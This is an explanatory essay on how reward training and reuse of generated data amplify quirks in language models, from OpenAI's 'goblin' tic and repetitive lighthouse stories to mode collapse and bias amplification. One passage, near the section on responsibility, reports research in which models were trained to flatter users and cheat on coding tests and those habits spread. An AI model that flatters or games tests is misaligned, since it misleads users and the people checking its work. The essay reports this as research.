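After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time, but a few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much bigger one.

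This time OpenAI found that creature words were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT offered. The setting worked through a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which described a playful and nerdy mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. The rate per response, compared with all other responses, was therefore

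(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

or about 78 times as high.

OpenAI argued from this concentration that its models had not simply picked up a fashion from the internet, because the goblins would then have spread more evenly. With a perfectly even spread, Nerdy would have had 2.5% of them.

The argument counts against a general fashion, which would affect all answers alike, but it is weaker against a narrower kind of reflection. As Stable Diffusion's captions showed, a model matches the part of its data that resembles the prompt. A request for playful nerdiness resembles the writing of people who play fantasy games, and they may well mention goblins far more often than others do. OpenAI concedes that the prompt partly explained the quirkiness.

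OpenAI's evidence about training is harder to dismiss. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. One of OpenAI's scores rewarded answers that suited the Nerdy personality. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy score was higher for the answers with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

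Both answers in each comparison responded to the same task, so the fantasy-game explanation cannot account for the difference in score. The answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways. Training would have made goblins more common either way. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference, which is an important omission.

### How a reward multiplies a habit

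Developers who train a model on rewards usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one, so a small β allows more drift. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out the standard derivation. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the new model's answers, of

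reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and the right-hand side of the formula. The divergence is smallest when the two match, so the best new model is the one the formula describes.

To see the effect on a habit, compare answers that contain it with answers that do not. Training multiplies the odds of the habit by exp(advantage / β), where the advantage is the extra reward that it earns. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of answers mention a goblin and that a mention earns an extra reward of 2β. The multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.39, and the new share is

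(0.01 × 7.39) / (0.01 × 7.39 + 0.99) ≈ 6.9%

An advantage of 4β would raise the same habit to about 36%, and one of 6β to about 80%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress this exponential growth and give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that β, an extra reward of only 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and put the goblin in more than 99% of answers.

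For a rare word, a rise of 175% would take an advantage of only about one β, because exp(1.01) is 2.75. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that is roughly what happened, since the company has not disclosed its penalty or the size of the reward. The formula also describes the end point of perfect training, which real training usually doesn't reach. But it does explain how a slight, unnoticed preference could produce a conspicuous habit.

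### From one personality to the rest

A model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so a change made for one prompt can affect answers to others. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each prompt separately. Under the formula, a reward given only with the Nerdy prompt should change only the Nerdy answers. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training both with and without it. The rate of mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

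Goblins can increase by the same proportion in Nerdy answers and in others, yet remain much more common in Nerdy ones. If the share mentioning goblins rose from 4% to 8% among Nerdy answers and from 0.05% to 0.1% among the rest, both rates would have doubled, but goblins would still be 80 times as common in Nerdy answers. So OpenAI's findings that the habit spread and that most goblins were in Nerdy answers are consistent.

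Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later studied what makes such a habit spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they fine-tuned two small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. They did this for each combination of 15 training prompts and four habits, including mentioning goblins and flattering the user, which produced 120 trained models. They scored each model's narrowness, which is the rate of the habit under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them under almost all the other prompts, while models trained under some of the more unusual prompts mostly mentioned them only under the training prompt.

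Zhao and colleagues explain this by how closely a prompt's persona resembles the model's default one. Before any fine-tuning, they gave a model 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged its internal activity, and measured the distance from the average without a system prompt. The greater the distance, the less the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. New habits also spread more widely in models that had first learned a different habit without a system prompt. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so habits may spread further in them than in a small open model fresh from its developer. Zhao and colleagues also trained their models by imitation, whereas OpenAI's goblin habit began with a reward.

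OpenAI describes another route, a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. The word becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model becomes even more likely to use the word.

The loop combines amplification with reflection. In the illustration above, the reward raises goblins from 1% to 6.9% of answers. If supervised fine-tuning on those answers reproduces them faithfully, the next model starts at 6.9%, and a second round with the same reward would take it to about 36%. Someone who compared the later model only with its fine-tuning data might conclude that supervised fine-tuning had introduced no distortion.

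GPT-5.5's behaviour fits this account. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. When OpenAI searched that model's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt, although OpenAI did not test the loop by training a second model without the reused answers.

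As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless the subject was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* called the rule "weirdly emphatic". The company later published a command that removes the rule, for people who liked the goblins.

A ban of this kind affects only the listed words, not the tendency behind them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested the equivalent for names, with 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Without countermeasures, two characters picked at random had the same name 7.3% of the time. When the researchers banned the most overused names, the models began overusing other names, and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half. A method that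 kept a running count of the names already used, and steered each new story away from them, cut the 7.3% to 0.4%.

### Elias and the lighthouse

*Character-Name Concentration* includes Elara and Elias among the overused names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to find out where these names come from. They gave four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7B version of OLMo that reasons before it answers. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", 48.1% "keeper", 26.5% "Elias", 16.7% "Mara" and 13.1% "Elara". At least one of these five words or six other occupations, including clockmaker and librarian, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

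Hamilton and Mimno write that the models differ little, but their counts suggest that the models differ more in the names they give characters than in their use of the lighthouse. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words and Claude only 9 times. Almost all uses of "Mara" came from GPT-5.4-Mini, and OLMo's most common name was "Elara".

They then looked for the words in several kinds of human and machine writing. The novels in the table are 2,700 English-language works published between 2007 and 2021. The web fiction consists of stories that a classifier picked out of OLMo 3's pretraining data. All figures are occurrences per million words.

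| Word | Novels | Web fiction | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | Stories by OLMo | Stories by all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

The word "lighthouse" appeared more than 400 times as often in OLMo's writing as in the fiction in its pretraining data, so reflection of the web cannot explain its frequency. Amateur writing does not explain it either, because only 235 of 272,600 human stories from a Reddit writing forum mention a lighthouse.

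The post-training data comes closer to OLMo's output, especially for the names. "Elara" is 90 times as common there as in web fiction, probably because chatbots wrote many of the answers. But OLMo still used the name about 60 times as often as the stories in that data did. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories there, and about 3,053 of them (3.9%) contain at least one of the 11 words. They conclude that a small set of examples had a disproportionate influence on what the model writes.

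The words are more common in the stories used for later stages of post-training. They appear in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Their frequency also varies by source, from 2.6% of the stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to 20.4% of those from one dataset of requests with several constraints. Hamilton and Mimno therefore suspect the preference and reward stages more than supervised fine-tuning.

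For DPO, their count is less informative than it looks, because it covers only the preferred answer in each pair. As with gender in the first OLMo, the contrast with the rejected answers matters more. If a telltale word appears in 8% of both the preferred and the rejected stories, the pairs don't train the model to use it more overall. They push its use up strongly if only 2% of the rejected stories contain it.

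The baseline may also be too broad. Much of the fiction in the post-training data is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, where the user has already chosen the characters. The bare request "Write a story" resembles a much smaller group of examples. Hamilton and Mimno report that the lighthouse stories are concentrated in generic fiction, though they do not dominate any topic. Suppose, for illustration, that 4,000 of the stories answered open requests and that half of the 3,053 telltale stories were among them. The share in that subset would be 38% instead of 3.9%, and most of the apparent amplification would disappear, much as it did when Seshadri and colleagues matched captions to prompts.

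Hamilton and Mimno offer a different guess, which they leave for future work. Many of the post-training stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content, and training may have taught models to avoid both, leaving the safe stories about lighthouses. This is probably not the whole explanation. For the 3,053 stories to make up 88.3% of what remains, a model would have to avoid 99.5% of the other 75,900, leaving only about 400. Fan fiction and adult content are common in the data, but they can hardly make up that large a share of those other stories.

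Removing the 3,053 stories from OLMo 3's data and repeating the post-training could settle much of this by showing whether Elias and Elara disappear. A test that needs less compute would be to have each saved version of the model write a few thousand stories and note when lighthouses first appear.

### Mode collapse, stage by stage

The lighthouse is an example of mode collapse, in which a model narrows to a few typical outputs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured mode collapse more generally in OLMo 3. They followed the Think model, which reasons before it answers, and the Instruct model, which answers directly. They collected 16 answers to every prompt from each saved version of these models, across 15 kinds of task, and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures are percentages of the base model's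 diversity.

| Model | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Both models went through the same three kinds of training but lost variety at different points, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the data. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million answers by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned version of the Think model and recovered some variety when it trained on answers from a wider range of sources.

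These results are some evidence against the suspicion that preference training led models to write about Elias in the lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno tested a reasoning version of OLMo, and in OLMo 3's reasoning line nearly all the narrowing happened during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training could still have determined which story the model settled on, since a model can narrow at one stage and acquire a particular favourite at another. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the formula with β does not describe that stage. When the institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, skipping the other two stages, the result kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This suggests that rewards do not always narrow a model, at least when they mostly concern tasks with checkable answers.

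Some loss of variety is welcome. A base model's answers to a maths problem differ partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues found that removing errors explained most of the loss on one set of programming tasks, but on a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers. Stories can't be filtered for correctness in this way. On a set of story prompts, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, and the finished models about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who reads a single story therefore gets a better one, but would have to read many to notice how similar they are.

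### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of mode collapse to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias, and they model it by splitting the reward into two parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × log(old probability)

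The old probability comes from a base model and represents how typical the text is. If α is zero, raters care only about usefulness, and if α is positive, they prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of this apparent bias may be good judgment, though, because the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer.

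Putting this reward into the earlier formula shows what follows when several answers are equally useful:

new probability is proportional to (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that the change becomes part of the model. Suppose a base model produces four equally good jokes about coffee 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the top joke rises to 53%. If α is nine times β, the exponent is 10 and it rises to about 95%. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same one each time, about a cup that files a police report because it "got mugged".

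Typicality bias cannot have caused the goblins, because the Nerdy score favoured an unusual word over a conventional one. It only partly explains the lighthouse. It explains why a model would tell one story over and over, but a preference for the typical should produce a typical story, and lighthouses are rare in novels and on the web. Raters' tastes also probably did not shape OLMo 3 directly, since its developers built many of its preference pairs by assuming that a large model's answer is better than a small one's. Those tastes could have influenced it indirectly, through the other chatbots whose answers it learned to imitate.

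Raters also don't account for all the narrowing in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. On a poetry task, the diversity score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and to 10.8% after preference training. The larger drop came before preference training, which then nearly halved the remaining diversity.

### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

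Post-training seems to hide the variety that a model learned in pretraining without erasing it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model asked to name a US state said California 95% of the time and Texas almost all the rest. When they asked it for a range of states with a probability for each, the probabilities came close to how often the states' names appear in a large collection of web text. The model could therefore reflect the proportions in the collection, but it exaggerated them heavily when it had to name a single state.

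Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied this split more closely, mainly in GPT-4o. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of attempts, much as other names become common when the usual ones are banned. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model answered A every time, although it correctly gave 70 and 30 when asked to describe the same distribution.

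Changing the temperature could not fix this. On some tasks the model gave its top answer such a high probability that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues also looked at where the problem arises, using five target distributions and an earlier model, OLMo 2. They measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. It was 24% for the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect. A Qwen2.5 base model given much more of that training had an error of 17%, compared with 20% for the original and 54% for the version trained to follow instructions. Post-training therefore worsened a weakness that the base models already had.

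The split matters to researchers who use chatbots to stand in for people in surveys. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions as 100 different Americans, and the pooled answers missed the real survey results by 46%. When they asked for the distribution of public opinion in a single request, the model's estimate missed by 22%. A researcher who relied on the pooled answers would conclude that the model exaggerates majority opinion, even though its single estimate was much closer to the public's views.

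Models can also err in the other direction. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by a collision ratio:

R = (how alike two of the model's answers are) / (how alike two people's answers are)

A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than they are. On survey questions, three of four small chatbots started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one wrote programs that differed more from each other than people's did. The human programs had all been accepted as correct, so some of this extra variety may have come from mistakes.

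When the researchers fine-tuned the models on enough human answers, the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. They also prove that the gap between the two likenesses can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the human answers, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. This extends the earlier argument that imitation favours reflection, and it implies that supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently narrow a model's range of answers. The effect depends on the examples, because a model learns a narrower range from two teacher models than from a large sample of people.

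### Responsibility for an accident

It is hard to hold users responsible for either habit. Someone who selected Nerdy had at least asked for playfulness, but a third of the goblins appeared in answers to people who had not selected it. Someone who types "Write a story" leaves the plot to the model and does not know that half of all such stories contain a lighthouse. The developers cannot blame the web either, because neither habit is common enough there to explain the output.

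Users can partly remedy this sameness. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But someone who has seen only one story has no reason to suspect that others would be similar, and so no reason to try this.

Developers made the decisive choices. OpenAI wrote the Nerdy score, decided how strongly to apply it, and reused the resulting answers as training examples. The Allen Institute chose which models OLMo 3 would imitate and which answers it would be trained to prefer, but it shares responsibility with the companies whose chatbots supplied many of those answers. Neither organisation wanted the result. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly" gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures, and there is no reason to doubt this, since the company gained nothing from the goblins.

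Foreseeability is a better test of responsibility here than intention, because a reward can produce an outcome that no one intended. Nobody could have predicted goblins in particular, but a formula that was standard years before GPT-5.1 implies that rewarding a style also multiplies whatever tends to accompany it. A developer can be expected to look for such side effects, and comparing word frequencies before and after training takes little work. OpenAI measured the rise in "goblin" in November 2025 and did not pursue it, which was a reasonable judgment about a harmless word. As a result, the company did not find the faulty reward until after GPT-5.5 had started training.

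A more harmful habit could spread in the same way and go unreported because it isn't funny. Zhao and colleagues trained models to flatter and to cheat on coding tests, among other habits, and both of these spread beyond the prompt used in training. When they added a penalty for changes to the default persona, cheating fell from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2%, and the models kept the accuracy they had gained from training. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good answers that the original model rarely gave, so that training favours all good answers equally. Only someone who controls the training can apply either method.

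The same is true of finding the cause. OpenAI could identify the Nerdy score as the cause because it had the scores, the answers written during training and the fine-tuning data. Outsiders have only its summary, which gives percentages without the counts behind them. Hamilton and Mimno could search OLMo 3's public data, but for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4-Mini they had to infer that similar preference data was involved. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could check this against their own data.

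## Models trained on the output of models

OpenAI's goblins spread partly because the company reused its models' answers as training examples. The same can happen without anyone planning it, when people post a model's text and pictures on the web and another developer collects them for training.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of software that tags photographs. If it tends to label female doctors as nurses, and some users publish its tags, the next version will learn from photos of female doctors labelled as nurses. Google's researchers had already met this problem in machine translation, and watermarked their system's translations to reduce the risk of training on them.

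### How a small distortion compounds

Suppose 70% of the engineers in text written by people are men, and every model produces a percentage two points higher than the one in its training data. In the first model's output, 72% of engineers are then men. The table shows the percentage for later models, depending on what developers train them on.

| Training data for each later model | After 1 retraining | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
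|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 74 | 82 | 92 | 100 |
| 80% previous model's output, 20% new human text | 73.6 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 80 |
| 50% previous model's output, 50% new human text | 73 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 74 |
| The original human text plus an equal amount of output from every earlier model | 73 | 74.9 | 76.0 | Keeps rising slowly |

In the first row, nothing holds the distortion back. In the next two, each batch of new human text pulls the share back towards 70%, and the rise stops once that pull equals the two points that each model adds. The total distortion in the long run is

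distortion added by each model / share of new human text

or 2 / 0.2 = 10 points in the second row and 2 / 0.5 = 4 points in the third.

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the same expression, which they write as δ × (m + k) / m, is an upper limit in a more general case, where old data stays in the training set and the distortion can vary. In each round, people add m examples and models add k, and δ is the most that a model's output can differ from its training data. The proof assumes that δ does not grow with the dataset.

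### When the loop stays stable

The size of δ depends heavily on how the model picks an answer. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset where two thirds are nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, so the share of nurses rises in the next dataset. A model that samples from its probabilities labels a random two thirds as nurses, so the share stays the same. Some classifiers that always pick the most likely label also behave like samplers if they have trained long enough to fit their training data almost perfectly.

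Taori and Hashimoto then ran the loop on real datasets. One was a collection of small pictures, half of them of dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when models labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when they labelled half.

The result was much worse for the photographs of activities in which researchers first measured amplification in 2017. For activities where women were about 70% of the people in the data, the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, this had risen to 97% when models labelled 80% of the pictures, and to 95% when they labelled half. The models also labelled a growing share of people as men in activities dominated by men. But the first model already accounted for 20 of the 25 to 27 percentage points of amplification, so a developer who fixed it would have prevented most of the amplification.

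They also used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to complete sentences over 13 rounds, with two ways of choosing words. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the likelier words, while beam search looks for the most likely passage as a whole. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text in this test, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. When models reduce a trait instead, that effect can also compound. About 23% of the human text was toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's, and with beam search the share fell to 11.5%.

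### The loss of rare cases

Even a model that samples faithfully can lose information over several generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this degeneration model collapse. (Mode collapse, by contrast, can happen in a single model.) It begins with rare cases. If something has probability q, the chance that a sample of M examples misses it altogether is

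(1 − q)^M

A sample of a thousand examples has a 37% chance of missing a case that occurs once in a thousand. A model trained only on a sample that misses the case can't learn about it, and neither can its successors.

If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, only one possibility eventually remains. The chance that a given possibility survives equals its original share. In the engineer example, even with no distortion, 70% of such loops would end with only men and 30% with only women. The average share of men across many loops would still be 70%, but each loop would end in complete amplification or complete reversal. For a common pattern, this takes about as many generations as there are examples, so it hardly matters in practice, but a rare case can vanish in one generation.

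Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles and then on its own continuations of them. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had different-coloured tails. The researchers used beam search, the less stable method in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, so ordinary sampling might have degraded the model less. They argue that rare cases matter for fairness because such cases often concern marginalised groups, but they did not measure how the model treated any group.

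In one experiment, performance declined only slightly when each round of training kept a random 10% of the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new data rarely replaces old data on the web. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors on held-out text grew with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites other work in which regular additions of new human data prevented collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds the caveat that a model trained on the accumulated mixture still performs worse than one trained purely on real data.

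This is a good reply to predictions that models will become useless, but it does not settle the question of bias. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that accumulation keeps the error below a fixed limit. Each generation adds a random error, which has less weight as the dataset grows. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65. Distortions that always point the same way do not cancel, so they add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which has no limit. In the last row of the table, this kind of distortion raises the share of men to 76% after 10 retrainings and about 80% after 100, even though the original text is kept.

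Accumulation also worked less well for pictures. Image models trained on celebrity portraits kept major variations such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses.

### One round with generated pictures

Experiments that directly measure social bias disagree. For *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate new pictures from the captions in two collections, CC3M and COCO. They replaced the real pictures with generated ones in steps of 20%, until no real pictures were left. They trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on 2.8 million pictures from CC3M, and two captioning models, ClipCap and Transformer, on the smaller COCO.

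The table shows how the gap between groups changed as generated pictures replaced real ones. The caption test measures how easily a classifier can guess a person's gender or skin tone from a model's caption, compared with a human's, when the words that state either one are removed.

| Test | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP: finding the right picture, CC3M | Fell | Rose | No change | No clear trend |
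| OpenCLIP: finding the right picture, COCO | No clear trend | – | No clear trend | – |
| OpenCLIP: how alike a group's faces look to the model | Fell | Fell | – | No clear trend |
| OpenCLIP: which faces fit "a photo of a person" | No clear trend | No clear trend | – | No clear trend |
| ClipCap: clues in captions | No clear trend | – | Rose | – |
| Transformer: clues in captions | No clear trend | – | No change | – |

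Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a consistent rise. The real pictures were already very unequal, with about ten lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned one in the labelled part of CC3M, so replacing them with biased generated pictures may have changed little. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which may have kept the new models from learning about gender or age. If the second explanation is right, the result may not hold for better generators, which do not blur faces.

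Chen and colleagues generated their images from full captions, which is another reason to expect small effects. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion amplifies gender imbalance far less with full captions than with short prompts, so the generator may have added little distortion of its own. Images that people make from short prompts and post online could have a larger effect. The experiment also covers only one round of training on generated images, so it cannot show whether a bias compounds.

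### Repeated training on news and biographies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, put GPT-2 through ten rounds of fine-tuning. They first trained it on 1,518 American political articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and had it continue passages from them. They trained each later version on the previous version's continuations. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the continuations as right-leaning before any fine-tuning, 53.7% after fine-tuning on the human articles, and 67.6% at the peak, in the sixth generation. The right-leaning share was already about 20 points above the articles' 33.3% before the model learned from its own output, and training on that output added about 14 more by the sixth generation.

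This result has two weaknesses. GPT-2 always wrote the most likely next word, which tends to make this kind of loop unstable. The classifier was built for human articles, but GPT-2's text deteriorated until it was largely incoherent. Even the first fine-tuned version produced one continuation that repeated the same few sentences about Donald Trump's position on deportation, and the classifier rated that text as centrist with 99.6% confidence. Some of the measured shift may therefore reflect how the classifier handles repetitive text.

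Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round reduced the right-leaning share to 41.9% by the tenth generation. Wang and colleagues conclude that this remedy can still fail, because the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% in another run that used it. But the human articles in that run were all centrist, so the first model damped the pattern and the last one came closer to reflecting it. The rise is therefore weak evidence of amplification.

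*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) included a necessary control, a model that kept training on human text. The researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and 27,752 biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model wrote new biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by following three examples. In each of five rounds, the researchers either trained the same model further or started again from the original.

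They then gave each model real biographies, asked it to choose between two professions for each one, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women. The table gives the typical gap across professions, in percentage points.

| Training | Start | Highest | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, continued biographies | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, biographies from examples | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
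| Fresh start, continued biographies | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Fresh start, biographies from examples | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |

In the first of these runs, the model was better at recognising male attorneys than female ones, and the gap grew from 21 points to 49. It was also better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and that gap grew from 9 points to 43.

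Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness declines before general ability does. The first round supports this, because the gap grew by 3 to 4 points in every run while scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 2. Later rounds are harder to interpret. Where the gap returned to 13.5, the knowledge score had fallen to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, and a model that guesses more treats men and women more alike. Some results also look noisy. Among people who work as models, the gap went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's between the fourth and fifth rounds.

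The strongest part of the study is its control, a model trained only on human-written biographies. That model also lost general knowledge, but its gender gap did not grow, so repeated training alone does not explain the gap in the other runs.

Experiments with small models like these show that a loop can strengthen a bias within a few rounds. The long-term result depends on how much distortion the model adds and how much new human text its developer uses, and these experiments can't measure either for current commercial models. Developers also filter their data and choose which generated text to keep, which the experiments mostly left out. Filtering could reduce the distortion or create it, as OpenAI's reward for nerdiness did.

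### The loop through people

New human data limits the distortion only if people have not picked up the model's bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that tested whether people pick up such bias. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

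The amplification came from noise in the labels. When the researchers trained the classifier on correct labels with 3% switched towards "sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels that leaned towards "sad" by the same 3%, it labelled every group "sad", because the majority label was the best guess, as with the ambiguous nurses.

New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer, and could change theirs. The table shows how often their first answer was "more sad". Cohen's d expresses the change in standard deviations, and values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large.

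| Whose answers participants saw | Before | During | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's | 49.9% | 56.3% | 0.84 |
| Other people's | 50.6% | 51.5% | 0.10 (could be chance) |

With the classifier, the share reached 61% in the last block of trials. The effect size fell to 0.49 when participants thought the classifier was a person, and it was 0.29 when they thought other people's answers came from an AI.

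In another task, participants estimated how many moving dots were heading right. An algorithm that exaggerated the number made their estimates more biased (d = 0.28), while an accurate one reduced their errors (d = 0.32). Both algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot also report that seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, made people more biased about who is likely to hold that job.

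These experiments measured people's judgments during or soon after exposure, and the researchers did not train a second classifier on the altered answers. The full loop is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. The earlier formula can show what it would mean. In the faces task, participants moved about 40% of the way from their own starting point to the classifier's. If writers absorbed 40% of a model's distortion, new human text would pull back only 60% as strongly, and the long-run distortion would be

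distortion added by each model / (share of new human text × 0.6)

If half the data came from people, the share of male engineers would settle at about 76.7% instead of 74%. Developers would also find the change harder to notice, because the human text they used as a baseline would have changed too.

### Responsibility for a shared distortion

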